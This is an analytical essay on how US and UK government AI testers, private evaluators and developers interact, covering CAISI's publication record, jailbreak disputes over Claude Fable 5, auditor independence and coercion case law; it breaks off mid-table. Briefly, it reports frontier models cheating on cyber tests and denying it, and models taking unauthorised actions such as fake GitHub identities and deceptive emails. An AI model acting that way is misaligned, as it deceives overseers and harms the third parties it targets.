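A developer that chooses the tests can pick ones that flatter its model. Some evaluation methods grew out of marketing, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told her that many evaluations fail to measure things like how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. (His firm sells evaluations, so he has an interest in saying so.)

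Officials have their own preferences about what to test and publish. The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models censored answers or repeated Communist Party talking points. In August 2026, Representative Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing those findings (Khanna, 2026). If so, officials chose a subject for the tests, and CAISI then stopped publishing the results without a public explanation. An official who wanted to delay an American model could simply add a slow test in the last week of a 30-day review.

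Test results can depend more on which version of a model is tested than on the test itself. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, filters screened every prompt and kept the ones they flagged from reaching Fable. For those prompts, testers got either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the benchmarking company Vals AI gave Fable 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus answered the ones the filters had blocked. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. The higher score partly measures another model and the lower one partly measures the filters, so neither shows how well Fable would do without filters. Only Anthropic could provide an unfiltered version. CAISI often receives models without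 safeguards, but it still has to trust that the developer has sent the right version.

Government pressure can also affect which version gets tested. Anthropic trained a new filter in June to block the jailbreak that officials had complained about. Such a filter will do well when officials repeat that jailbreak, but they will learn little from the result about how well it blocks other attacks.

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If a thorough evaluation cost $500,000 in staff and computing, the budget would pay for 20. Developers can help, as Anthropic has promised to do by providing computing power for government testing and sending staff to work alongside the evaluators. This should improve the tests, but CAISI might hesitate to criticise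 a company whose computers it needs for the next test. CAISI also depends on politicians for its budget, so it has a reason not to publish anything that would annoy them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, which would make CAISI less dependent on developers.

People who accept the same test result may still disagree about what it means, as Anthropic and the administration did over the June jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack needs and how easily someone could find the technique. An agreed scale would make it harder for officials who are annoyed with a company to exaggerate a flaw. But developers are writing the scale, and the comparison with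 existing tools will become more lenient as AI improves. A jailbreak that scores high today would score lower once a rival's public model could do the same thing, even if the jailbreak were still just as dangerous to a hospital's computers.

A developer can ignore a finding if it alone decides how to respond. If the government decides, the finding may cost the company billions, so people on both sides have a reason to pressure the tester. A CAISI researcher who found a moderate flaw in Fable on 29 June would have known that reporting it might keep the model offline longer, and that playing it down might help end an embarrassing dispute.

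### The tester and the enforcer

CAISI and BIS, the export-control bureau, both answer to the commerce secretary. At a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported on in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said the June order against Anthropic was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was a job for another part of the department and named CAISI. He also said the order had not needed review by other departments, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications.

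Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in President Trump's executive order. Lutnick had already warned Anthropic that export controls might return if it broke its promises. Kessler's warning applied to every developer and openly tied a voluntary review to a penalty. It gave them all reason to raise their estimate of Δp, the term in the participation inequality for the added risk of punishment from refusing.

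Housing the tester and the enforcer in the same department can make developers less candid. If a developer found a serious jailbreak in its own model a week before launch, CAISI could help fix it, but BIS could use the finding to justify an export order. Unlike a bank under examination, the developer can choose what to hand over, so testers may never hear about the problem.

CAISI's staff can also come under pressure. Once Lutnick has restricted a model, a finding that its safeguards were sound would embarrass him, and he heads their department.

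A good argument for keeping the two together is that an enforcer without technical help may act on a rumour. BIS can ask CAISI whether a jailbreak is serious before shutting down a product. It is unclear how much the department benefited from this in June. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he credited BIS's evaluation of the risk of the models being diverted, whereas Kessler later described assessment as CAISI's job. Both could be right if BIS relied on CAISI's tests, but Fox Business reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

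### CAISI's reported verdict on Fable

On 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The safeguards may well be that strong, since Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak before the launch.

However, both sides needed a favourable verdict. Anthropic had to reassure customers and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Commerce Department had to explain why a model that no foreigner could use on 12 June was safe to release less than three weeks later. CAISI's researchers worked for the department, and Anthropic wrote the announcement on the day Lutnick warned that he might reimpose the controls. Readers therefore can't tell whether CAISI would have given the same verdict without the dispute, or whether Anthropic felt free to describe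 any disagreement. "Extraordinarily strong" could be the researchers' own phrase or Anthropic's summary of a longer assessment that included reservations.

The verdict on the old safeguards is also hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. If CAISI makes the department's risk assessments and thought those safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its view of them is very unlikely to have been the reason for the order. CAISI may have changed its mind after more testing, or officials may have been more worried about who was using Mythos than about the safeguards.

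CAISI does not appear to have published its own account. On 6 December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's publications included evaluations of Chinese models and guidance on testing, but nothing on Fable's safeguards. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while they implemented Trump's executive order. CAISI's silence therefore does not suggest that it disagreed with Anthropic, but if its researchers did disagree, they may not have been free to say so.

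### Whom to trust as an evaluator

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of running CAISI within days of getting it. The White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. But a Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" and had chosen Chris Fall while Burns was still joining.

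Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director has been CAISI's acting head since. By November, the administration had renamed the centre CAISSI, with the extra S for "super intelligence". ABC News cites two anonymous former officials who said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and funding.

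Burns would have had a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic's models, but he could have recused himself from those tests. Excluding everyone who has worked for a leading developer would rule out many of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

Private evaluators face the same objection. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI risk. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. This answers the complaint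 about the investigation well, but METR would need to disclose the connection in any future work on OpenAI.

Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, but the proposed alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen is a defence contractor, so it has a reason not to upset the government. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would require them to trust their fiercest competitors. A White House official told Curi that the top companies needed to agree on what they wanted. If those companies also decided which evaluators were acceptable, evaluators would have to stay on good terms with the companies they were judging.

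Refusing developers' money makes METR more independent, but it still can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. If it publishes a harsh report, it could lose access to the next one. Outsiders also struggle to check published results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal tools, large amounts of computing power or settings that the public could not use. Simula found similar practices across the industry, and said Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about some aspects of its testing.

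A developer's terms can stop a test even after the model is released. Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable because it did not want to hand over its secret questions to Anthropic.

### The Gujarat experiment

Under the White House accord, six developers have agreed to hire their own external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The Indian state of Gujarat began using a similar arrangement to monitor factory pollution in 1996. Highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the state's pollution board.

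As safeguards, the system barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board strike them off for inaccurate reports. But some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as $200–300, less than it usually cost to take the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the pollution board's help. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these private audits. In each region, they randomly selected half the plants for a new system:

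- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to use.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

The repeat visits made systematic cheating risky. If an auditor invented ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of being checked, the chance that none would be checked was 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

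At plants that still chose and paid their auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed that the plant met the legal standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The same auditors reported more truthfully under the new system than when plants hired them directly, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

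Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). It fell most at the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

These results are a good reason to worry about developers choosing their own auditors, but they do not show how often AI auditors would cheat. A large audit firm has more of a reputation to protect than one that sells reports for $200. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a company's safety controls work. The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

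The experiment also cannot show what happens when the government wants a false result, because the pollution board, which had helped design the trial, wanted accurate audits it could use for enforcement. The new system made auditors less dependent on plants but more dependent on whoever ran the central pool. A minister who wanted a favoured factory to pass could have pressured whoever held that position.

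### Can pressure make testing more independent?

Government pressure can free testers from having to please developers. A tester who relies on goodwill has to accept a developer's terms, even if the developer refuses to provide a model without safeguards or allows only three days to test it. If officials can insist on proper access, the tester can also criticise this year's model without worrying about losing access to next year's. After the June order, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models. In September, it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, which had no comparable power over the company, though American pressure may have been one reason for the decision to withhold it.

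In Gujarat, compulsion alone did not make the audits honest. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, whether or not it was in the new system. This got auditors into the plants, but when the plant chose and paid the auditor, nearly a third of readings were still false passes.

Pressure is most likely to help if officials use it to get access and then do not interfere with the findings. In June, they also wanted a particular outcome, first the withdrawal of Fable and then a stronger filter. Such pressure may still make a model safer, but it gives the government a stake in the result. CAISI then had to judge the filter that officials had pushed Anthropic to build.

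### How to protect testers

The most obvious remedy for CAISI's conflict of interest is to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department, so that its staff no longer work for the official who signs export orders. This would help less if CAISI and BIS both still took instructions from the White House. Making CAISI an independent agency might not solve the problem either. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight.

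A narrower rule might achieve more by letting BIS use a developer's test results only after CAISI had referred them in writing and explained the danger. Developers would then know when sharing a flaw could lead to a penalty, and investigators could later see who had asked for the restriction and why. The rule would need to let CAISI make an urgent referral within hours.

CAISI and the developer could also agree before testing on a plan that specifies the model version, the tests, the time allowed and the results that would cause serious concern. Neither side could then quietly drop an awkward test, and officials could not invent a new standard after seeing the results. The questions could stay secret if a third party held a sealed copy. Testers would still need room to investigate surprises, but they could label those findings as additions. The White House's review framework may contain similar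 rules, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether officials followed them.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes something close to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to developers. It could also copy Gujarat's repeat visits by having a second evaluator rerun a fifth of the tests on the same model version. But the fee system would be opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could stay out. There may be few qualified evaluators. If only six could test a frontier model and two had ties to its developer, the clearinghouse would have four to choose from. The clearinghouse would also need published accreditation standards based on skill and financial independence. Without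 them, an administration that disliked METR's views on AI risk could keep METR off the list.

Unlike these measures, a protected right to publish would stop officials from suppressing a finding if it let testers release their conclusions after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, with dangerous details removed, and gave neither the developer nor the government a veto. On 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd made the milder request that the White House let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd.

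A private evaluator could secure the right to publish by writing it into its contract with the developer, though it might have to give up some access. CAISI could negotiate the same right with a developer, but its superiors could still order it not to publish. Its staff would need a right that those superiors could not withdraw, which would probably require an act of Congress.

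## What pressure does to disclosure

Even a protected right to publish would be of limited use if CAISI's testers had little to reveal, and what they know depends partly on what developers tell them. The developer and the government can share information about a model's weaknesses with each other or with the public. Pressure on a developer can make it tell officials more while reducing what everyone else learns.

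### Who learned more after June

Anthropic's promises after the June export order were mostly about telling the government more. They included notifying officials of significant jailbreaks and joining a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Officials will also see the company's threat reports before the public does, which gives them early warning but also a chance to ask for cuts. There is no public evidence that they have asked for any, though outsiders would probably not hear about it if they had.

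Officials promised less in return. Trump's executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers, as a letter from Senator Ted Budd's office points out. If the source close to Anthropic is right about the first call in June, officials didn't describe the jailbreak when they asked the company to withdraw Fable. Developers need that information to fix a flaw. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent within a business day in 2025 because CAISI had told it exactly what was wrong.

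*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), NIST's slides for a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Anthropic's June promises are closer to incident reporting, because most of the information goes to the government and none goes to outside researchers. The company also opened a programme for researchers to send it jailbreaks, but it can learn more about its model this way without necessarily telling the public anything.

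### When reporting a weakness costs too much

Suppose a developer finds a weakness in its own safeguards. If it tells the government, there is a 10% chance of a shutdown that would cost $2 billion, so reporting has an expected cost of $200 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that someone will discover the weakness and the concealment, which would cost $3 billion. Hiding the weakness has an expected cost of $150 million, so the developer hides it.

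Now suppose officials promise to protect companies that report promptly, and the company believes them enough to put the chance of a shutdown at 2%. The expected cost of reporting is then $40 million, so the company reports. It would report at any chance below 7.5%, because 7.5% of $2 billion is $150 million.

Officials could also get the company to report by making concealment riskier. Without any protection, the company would report if the chance of discovery rose above about 6.7%, or if the loss from discovery rose above $4 billion. Pressure therefore encourages reporting if companies expect officials to target concealment, but discourages it if they expect officials to target whoever admits a flaw. The June order may have had both effects. Developers learned that outsiders can find flaws quickly, because Amazon's researchers got around some of Fable's safeguards within two days of its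 launch. They also learned that officials might restrict a model over a jailbreak its developer considered minor.

A company could also avoid the choice by looking less hard for weaknesses. If someone else found a flaw the company hadn't known about, nobody could accuse it of a cover-up, and the loss might be only $1 billion. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost of ignorance would be $50 million, less than either reporting or hiding without protection. Fear of the government's reaction could then reduce testing inside the company, where most testing happens.

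### What aviation's reporting system can teach

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines' crews.

The Federal Aviation Administration started a safety reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them, so in 1976 it gave NASA the job of collecting reports, which created the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

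A pilot who accidentally strays from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts may ask the pilot for more details before they remove the names, and they return a slip as proof of filing. The FAA can't use the report against the pilot. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot reported within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. These protections don't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA sends out safety alerts and puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database.

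NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. This is good evidence that people will admit mistakes to a body they trust, although it doesn't show how many would have reported without the protection. NASA also warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. A pilot has the most to gain from filing when a controller has probably noticed the mistake. If controllers got software that flagged every altitude error, reports of such errors might rise even if pilots were flying no worse. Likewise, a developer that reports twenty jailbreaks may be looking harder than one that reports two.

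Aviation supports the reasoning in the example, but AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. There are five major American developers, so a description of the flaw might identify the company. In June, anyone who read that a model's filters passed blocked prompts to a weaker model would have guessed that the filters were Fable's.

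A pilot's mistake is also usually over by the time NASA hears about it, whereas attackers may still be able to use a weakness in a model. If that weakness could help them shut down a hospital, officials should not promise to leave the model online. If a flaw is so serious that even sympathetic officials would order a shutdown half the time, reporting it would cost the company $1 billion in expectation, and a promise not to punish would not reduce that cost. If discovery would cost it $3 billion, the company would report the flaw only when it thought the chance of discovery was above one in three. Protection therefore works best for moderate flaws. For the worst ones, developers also need good reason to fear being caught hiding them, or a way to fix them with the government's help before anyone considers a shutdown.

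Finally, NASA has no power over pilots' licences, while CAISI shares a department with the bureau that restricted Fable.

### How much CAISI has published

Few of the more than 40 evaluations that NIST had counted by May 2026 are public. In late 2024, under its old name, CAISI published two joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart, one of an Anthropic model and one of an OpenAI model. It later published three assessments of Chinese models, covering several DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. That makes five reports from more than 40 evaluations, or less than one in eight, but the figure is rough because one report can cover several evaluations and NIST's running list of publications is incomplete. For example, the list omits NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

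CAISI has published three more assessments since June, again all of Chinese models. It publishes some results for American models, but as points of comparison. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then about five months old. It also reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards do. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long, and there is no public report of that length on Fable or GPT-5.6.

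A bad result for a Chinese model does not hurt the administration or American developers. CAISI published its assessment of the next version, GLM-5.3, on 17 September, and a team at Anthropic published its own twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, and that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. These findings are useful to people defending computer networks, and they are also good advertising for Claude.

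The public depends largely on developers' system cards for information about American models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, describes CAISI's cyber tests in two short paragraphs and gives no scores. CAISI's experts saw a "marginal increase" in capabilities over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but readers can't tell how large that increase was.

The same card gives much more detail about UK AISI's tests. Given five attempts at each expert-level task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them, with a margin of error of 12.9 points. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with a margin of 19.8 points. Readers can see that these ranges overlap, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. UK AISI also noted that the model would probably have done better with a larger computing budget. Nobody has said whether OpenAI or CAISI chose to leave out CAISI's numbers.

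The difference continued in the next round of releases. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found none or reported them only in private. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. CAISI's results were already thin in April, so the events of June can't explain all of the difference.

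### Was CAISI told to stop publishing?

According to Gizmodo, an anonymously sourced Wall Street Journal report of 9 June named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who told CAISI to stop. A White House spokeswoman did not confirm or deny it, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Budd's letter, addressed to Cairncross among others, mentions "reports" of the instruction, so it adds no independent evidence. Transformer states as fact that the administration stopped publication in June, but cites no separate source.

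CAISI's record rules out a lasting ban on all publication. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, less than six weeks after the Journal's report. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. A temporary pause is therefore believable, but the claim is wrong for the period since mid-July. It is hard to tell whether anything changed for American models, because CAISI had published so little about them before.

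The subjects CAISI covers may have changed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* included censorship among its main findings in 2025. The summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment does not mention censorship. This fits Representative Khanna's complaint that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings, though CAISI may also have decided that hacking was more urgent.

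### What Britain publishes

UK AISI has shown that a government tester can publish unflattering results about American models. In July it reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

UK AISI also published an account that embarrassed it. During its cyber tests that month, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had given them internet access and turned off key safeguards.

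Publishing may discourage further outside testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after this episode. The accident or the publicity may also have contributed to the company's unexplained decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September.

### Secret tests and secret rules

There are good reasons to classify parts of the American system. Leaked questions from a cyber test would let developers game it and show attackers which techniques worked. Semafor argued in August that early access to models gives the government a head start on cyberattacks and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. It also conceded that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to keep people safe.

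These reasons apply much less to the rules of the review framework, which the White House has also not published. A hacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review takes or which office runs it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

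| Information | Harm from publishing it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and attack methods | High, because developers could train on them and attackers could copy them | Testers, and the affected developer once there is a flaw to fix |
| The threshold for a covered model | Moderate, because a developer could aim just below it | Any developer that might reach it |
| Overall results | Low once the model is public and its developer has fixed urgent flaws | Customers, researchers and other governments |
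| Deadlines, responsibilities and appeals | Very low | Everyone affected by the review |

People briefed on the framework told Axios that employees would have limited access to the model during a review. This could mean government employees, which would be an ordinary security measure, but Nolan thinks it might mean the developer's own staff. In that case, a company that uses its newest model to write code would lose it for up to 30 days, and c, the cost of taking part in the testing, as used in the participation inequality, could be much higher than it appears. Because the rules are secret, a developer outside the briefing can't find out which reading is right before deciding whether to join.

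Nolan reports that some smaller developers of open models also fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed ones. The framework does not cover open models, so these developers may have no way to earn that approval, and they can't read the terms to check. Outside researchers don't know what the government already tests, so they may repeat its work or miss the same dangers it does. Masnick (2026), in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad*, suggests that the White House is hiding the rules because they would reveal who wrote them. This is speculation, but the White House could easily disprove it by publishing the rules.

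Axios reports in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that it is also unclear whether any foreign government can become a trusted partner. European Union officials had good reason to want an answer after the EU lost access to Mythos in June. Axios also reports that the framework is expected to include nondisclosure requirements, so the companies that know the rules may not be free to explain them.

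### Ways to tell the public more

The easiest improvement would be a public summary of every completed test. A useful summary would come from the testers, unlike Anthropic's account of CAISI's verdict on Fable. It would give the model version, how long the testers had to test it, the main scores with margins of error, and the work they could not finish. UK AISI's part of the GPT-5.5 card comes close to this. If even this were too sensitive, CAISI could publish a list of the models it had tested and when, so that Congress could at least see which developers' models had gone untested.

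Testers need to delay publishing some details. Software researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. For AI, that delay would suit attack methods but not general results, which would often come out just as the model's successor arrived. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 less than three months after GPT-5.5's system card. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment 31 days after the model's release, so a month should be long enough for a summary. The testers could publish the attack method later, or never if the developer could not fix the flaw.

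Protected reporting would inform officials before it informed the public. The Commerce Department could announce that it will not base an export restriction on a report that a developer submits promptly, unless the flaw poses a serious and immediate danger. Developers might not believe it, and a company that remembered Lutnick's written warning to Anthropic might still put its risk at 10%. Developers would find it easier to trust an outside body like NASA, which could receive the reports, alert other developers to the same weakness and publish an annual account of the kinds of flaws it had seen. Because there are so few companies, it would have to combine their reports and leave out details that identified a model, so the public would learn more about the industry's problems than about any one product.

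## Courts, Congress and who can be held to account

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a decision. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, officials could say they had only asked and the company had agreed, while OpenAI could say it had little choice, two weeks after an export order led a competitor to switch off its best models. A customer who lost money because of the delay had no order to challenge.

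The same confusion could follow an incident. Suppose CAISI tests a model for two weeks and finds nothing alarming, and a month after launch criminals use the model to shut down a port. The developer could say that the government tested the model. CAISI could reply that two weeks was too short, that it had no power to stop the launch and that the company made the decision. Even if all of this were true, the port's owners would not know whom to hold responsible.

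Politicians may claim credit for a decision that a court later attributes to the company. In the 1990s, National Public Radio cancelled planned commentaries by Mumia Abu-Jamal, a prisoner on death row, after members of Congress allegedly threatened its funding. Senator Bob Dole boasted in the Senate that listeners would have heard Abu-Jamal if Congress had not stepped in. Lakier recounts that when Abu-Jamal sued, a court ruled that the decision was legally the network's own because it could have refused. Companies may also deny that anyone pressured them. Executives at the card companies that dropped Backpage said Sheriff Dart had not coerced them, but the appeals court decided that he had.

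### From *Bantam Books* to two billboard cases

Rhode Island also argued that companies were free to choose. Its book commission had sent notices listing 106 books and magazines, and the state's highest court held that booksellers could ignore them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court agreed that refusing would have broken no law. But Justice William Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", and the Court called it naive to treat the notices as mere legal advice.

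The Court looked at what the commission was trying to do and how distributors understood its notices, not at its formal powers. It never decided whether any of the books was obscene, because the commission had bypassed the courts responsible for deciding that. Officials could still talk privately to booksellers if the aim was genuinely to help them obey the law.

The Supreme Court did not return to the subject for six decades, and lower courts disagreed about how much pressure was too much. In one of two billboard disputes that Lakier compares, the Staten Island borough president wrote to a billboard company about a religious group's anti-gay signs and reminded it of the "substantial economic benefits" it earned locally. He had no direct power over the company, but in 2003 an appeals court let the case go ahead because a jury could find an implied threat.

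In New Hope, a town council asked a bank to remove billboards from the bank's land and mentioned possible "legal procedures". The bank, which hoped to develop the land, ended the billboard owner's lease. Its manager testified that he wanted to stay in the council's "good graces". A different appeals court dismissed the billboard owner's case in 1984, partly because the council could threaten only civil or administrative proceedings under a zoning ordinance it had not yet drafted. An AI developer that gave in to a vague hint about exports would have a much stronger case under the Staten Island ruling than under the New Hope one.

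### *NRA v. Vullo*

Maria Vullo ran the department that regulates insurers in New York. In 2017, the department began enforcement action over Carry Guard, an insurance programme promoted by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The policy covered costs from using a licensed gun, even in a murder, and such coverage was illegal in New York.

In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school. According to the NRA's complaint, which Bambauer summarises, Vullo then met one insurer and offered to overlook its violations of insurance law if it stopped covering gun groups, especially the NRA, and the insurer agreed. Two months later, she sent letters encouraging the companies she regulated to consider how dealing with such groups might harm their reputations. Firms involved in Carry Guard later admitted breaking the law, paid millions of dollars in fines and agreed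 to stop offering programmes the NRA endorsed.

Appeals courts, including the one that first heard Vullo's case, had been using four factors to identify coercion: the official's word choice and tone, whether the official had regulatory authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The Supreme Court weighed much the same factors in 2024. Vullo regulated the insurers directly, she had allegedly offered leniency in exchange for dropping the NRA, and the insurers had quickly done what she wanted.

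The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA had a plausible First Amendment claim, because an official may not coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing someone's speech. The claim was plausible even though the insurance was illegal and Vullo had acted against insurance policies rather than the NRA's statements. But the case was at an early stage, so the Court had to assume the NRA's allegations were true, and no court has since decided whether they are.

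In July 2025 the appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity in the NRA's lawsuit. This protects officials from damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Earlier cases had involved pressure on expressive businesses, such as publishing, and not on activities like underwriting insurance (Insurance Business, *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator*). The court also pointed to the "markedly attenuated link" between lawful enforcement against the insurers and harm to the NRA's speech (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 23 February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, 2026).

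Future state officials will find that defence harder to use, because the 2024 ruling has made the law clearer. Federal officials are better protected from damages claims. In *Testimony of Will Creeley* (2025), the legal director of the free-speech group FIRE told a Senate committee that people cannot sue federal officials for damages over First Amendment violations. A developer could therefore get a court order to stop a commerce secretary's threats, but could not recover First Amendment damages from the secretary for the losses they caused.

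### When pressure serves democracy

Lakier argues that some official pressure is good for democracy. Elected officials can make powerful companies respond to public concerns, and when they do so openly, they contribute to public debate. Security experts can warn a company about dangers it has missed. Police can explain a legal risk and prevent a crime without putting anyone through a trial.

Lakier argues that government pressure becomes unlawful when officials intend it to get around constitutional limits on their formal powers. She reads *Vullo* as barring any threat or promised benefit made for that purpose, however small the threat and whether or not it works. That would end the New Hope approach, but she acknowledges that lower courts may miss the change because the justices did not expressly reject that approach. Bambauer notes that the Court set out no method for future cases and that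 Justice Neil Gorsuch thought it would be unwise to do so.

CAISI's warnings about jailbreaks fit Lakier's account of useful pressure well. The White House's review framework fits less well, because officials explained it privately to invited companies, so voters cannot judge what the officials asked for. But the framework is not unconstitutional under Lakier's test, because officials who press for access to a model are mostly working around the lack of a statute, not a constitutional limit.

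### Two requests for a model

The four factors give quite different results in two hypothetical cases. In the first, a CAISI scientist emails a developer to ask for three weeks with its next model, describes a flaw her team found in the last one, and says the company is free to decline. In the second, an export official tells the developer that its pending licence will "move more smoothly" once CAISI has the model.

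| Factor | The scientist's email | The export official's message |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice and tone | Gives reasons and says the company may decline | Polite, but makes the licence depend on access |
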